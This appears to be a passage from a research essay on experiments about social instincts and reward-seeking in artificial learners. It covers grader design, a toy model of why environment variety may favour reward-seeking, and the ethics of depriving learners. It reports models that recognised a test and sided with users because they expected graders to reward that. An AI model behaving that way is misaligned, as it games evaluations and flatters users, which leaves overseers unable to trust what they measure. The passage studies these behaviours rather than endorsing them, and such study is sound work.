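| follows a fixed habit | blue | blue | 0 |

The grader should be an automatic score rather than a villager, because a learner with Approval Reward is supposed to care what the villagers think of it. Even a gap of −1 doesn't prove that the learner cares. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognized the setup as a test and sided with users because they expected graders to reward that. Using training to change the learner's beliefs about what the grader wants makes this harder than stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, but doesn't rule it out.

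The variety of the village matters here too. An experimenter would want many kinds of accident and companion, so that learners don't just memorize what to do. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that variety can also favor reward-seeking:

1. In each environment, a learner can succeed through a local skill or by working out what earns reward there.
2. Success with either approach makes the learner use it more, and some of this carries over to other environments.
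3. Working out what earns reward is useful everywhere, so it may carry over better than a local skill.
4. Each added environment then gives reward-seeking another push, until it wins even if it was rare at the start.

For example, if practice in one environment carries over to each of the others at a tenth of its strength for reward-seeking and a hundredth for local skills, then in 101 environments reward-seeking gets 11 times the practice it would get in one, and a local skill gets twice as much. The conclusion depends on reward-seeking having some advantage in skill and carrying over at least as well as the alternatives. The model also leaves out any disadvantage of thinking about reward, which a commenter considers important. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a more general way to measure which training pressures make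 a trait more common.

If the learner's drives reward concern for others in every environment, that concern is also useful across many environments, so variety could strengthen it in the same way. Whether variety strengthens concern or reward-seeking more may depend on whether the learner can more easily work out what its companions need or what the grader rewards. The experimenter should therefore keep variety equal across arms and measure the grader gap in each. Otherwise, replacing a dozen different peers with a dozen identical ones could reduce reward-seeking only because it reduces variety, and peers would wrongly look harmful.

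### Depriving learners that might suffer

Withholding company from an artificial learner raises an ethical concern if the learner can suffer, as the monkeys did in Harlow's notorious isolation experiments. A short program with hand-written rules is unlikely to warrant that concern, and Sanyal explicitly makes no claim about the moral status of his food-sharing agent. But on Byrnes's account, a learner needs unpleasant feelings of its own to register anyone else's, so the concern grows as a learner comes closer to having what the study requires.

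Asking the agent is unlikely to establish whether it has formed social instincts. Zhong's model always denied having feelings or suffering before training. After training, many versions claimed to have feelings and a few claimed to suffer, but many also answered yes to almost any question.

The choice of design affects how much deprivation the study causes. Removing one component at a time deprives 234 learners of one component each. The full factorial raises fewer than half as many learners in total as the single-removal design, but 84 of its 128 lack three or more components, and two lack all six. If severe deprivation is much worse than mild deprivation, the smaller study could do more harm. This is another reason to begin with single removals and to use joint removals only where the results make them necessary.

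Experimenters can also reduce the risk by starting with the simplest learners that could answer the question, limiting the strength and duration of any unpleasant signal, and stopping an arm early once its result is clear. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* lists a possible moral obligation to an AI among several reasons for giving it what it wants when doing so takes few resources. A deprived learner could have plenty of food and interesting things to explore, as long as learners in every other arm had them too. The study already requires restoring the missing component to one copy of each learner afterwards, and this would also be a modest form of repair. The other copy should get the component back as soon as the comparison is over.
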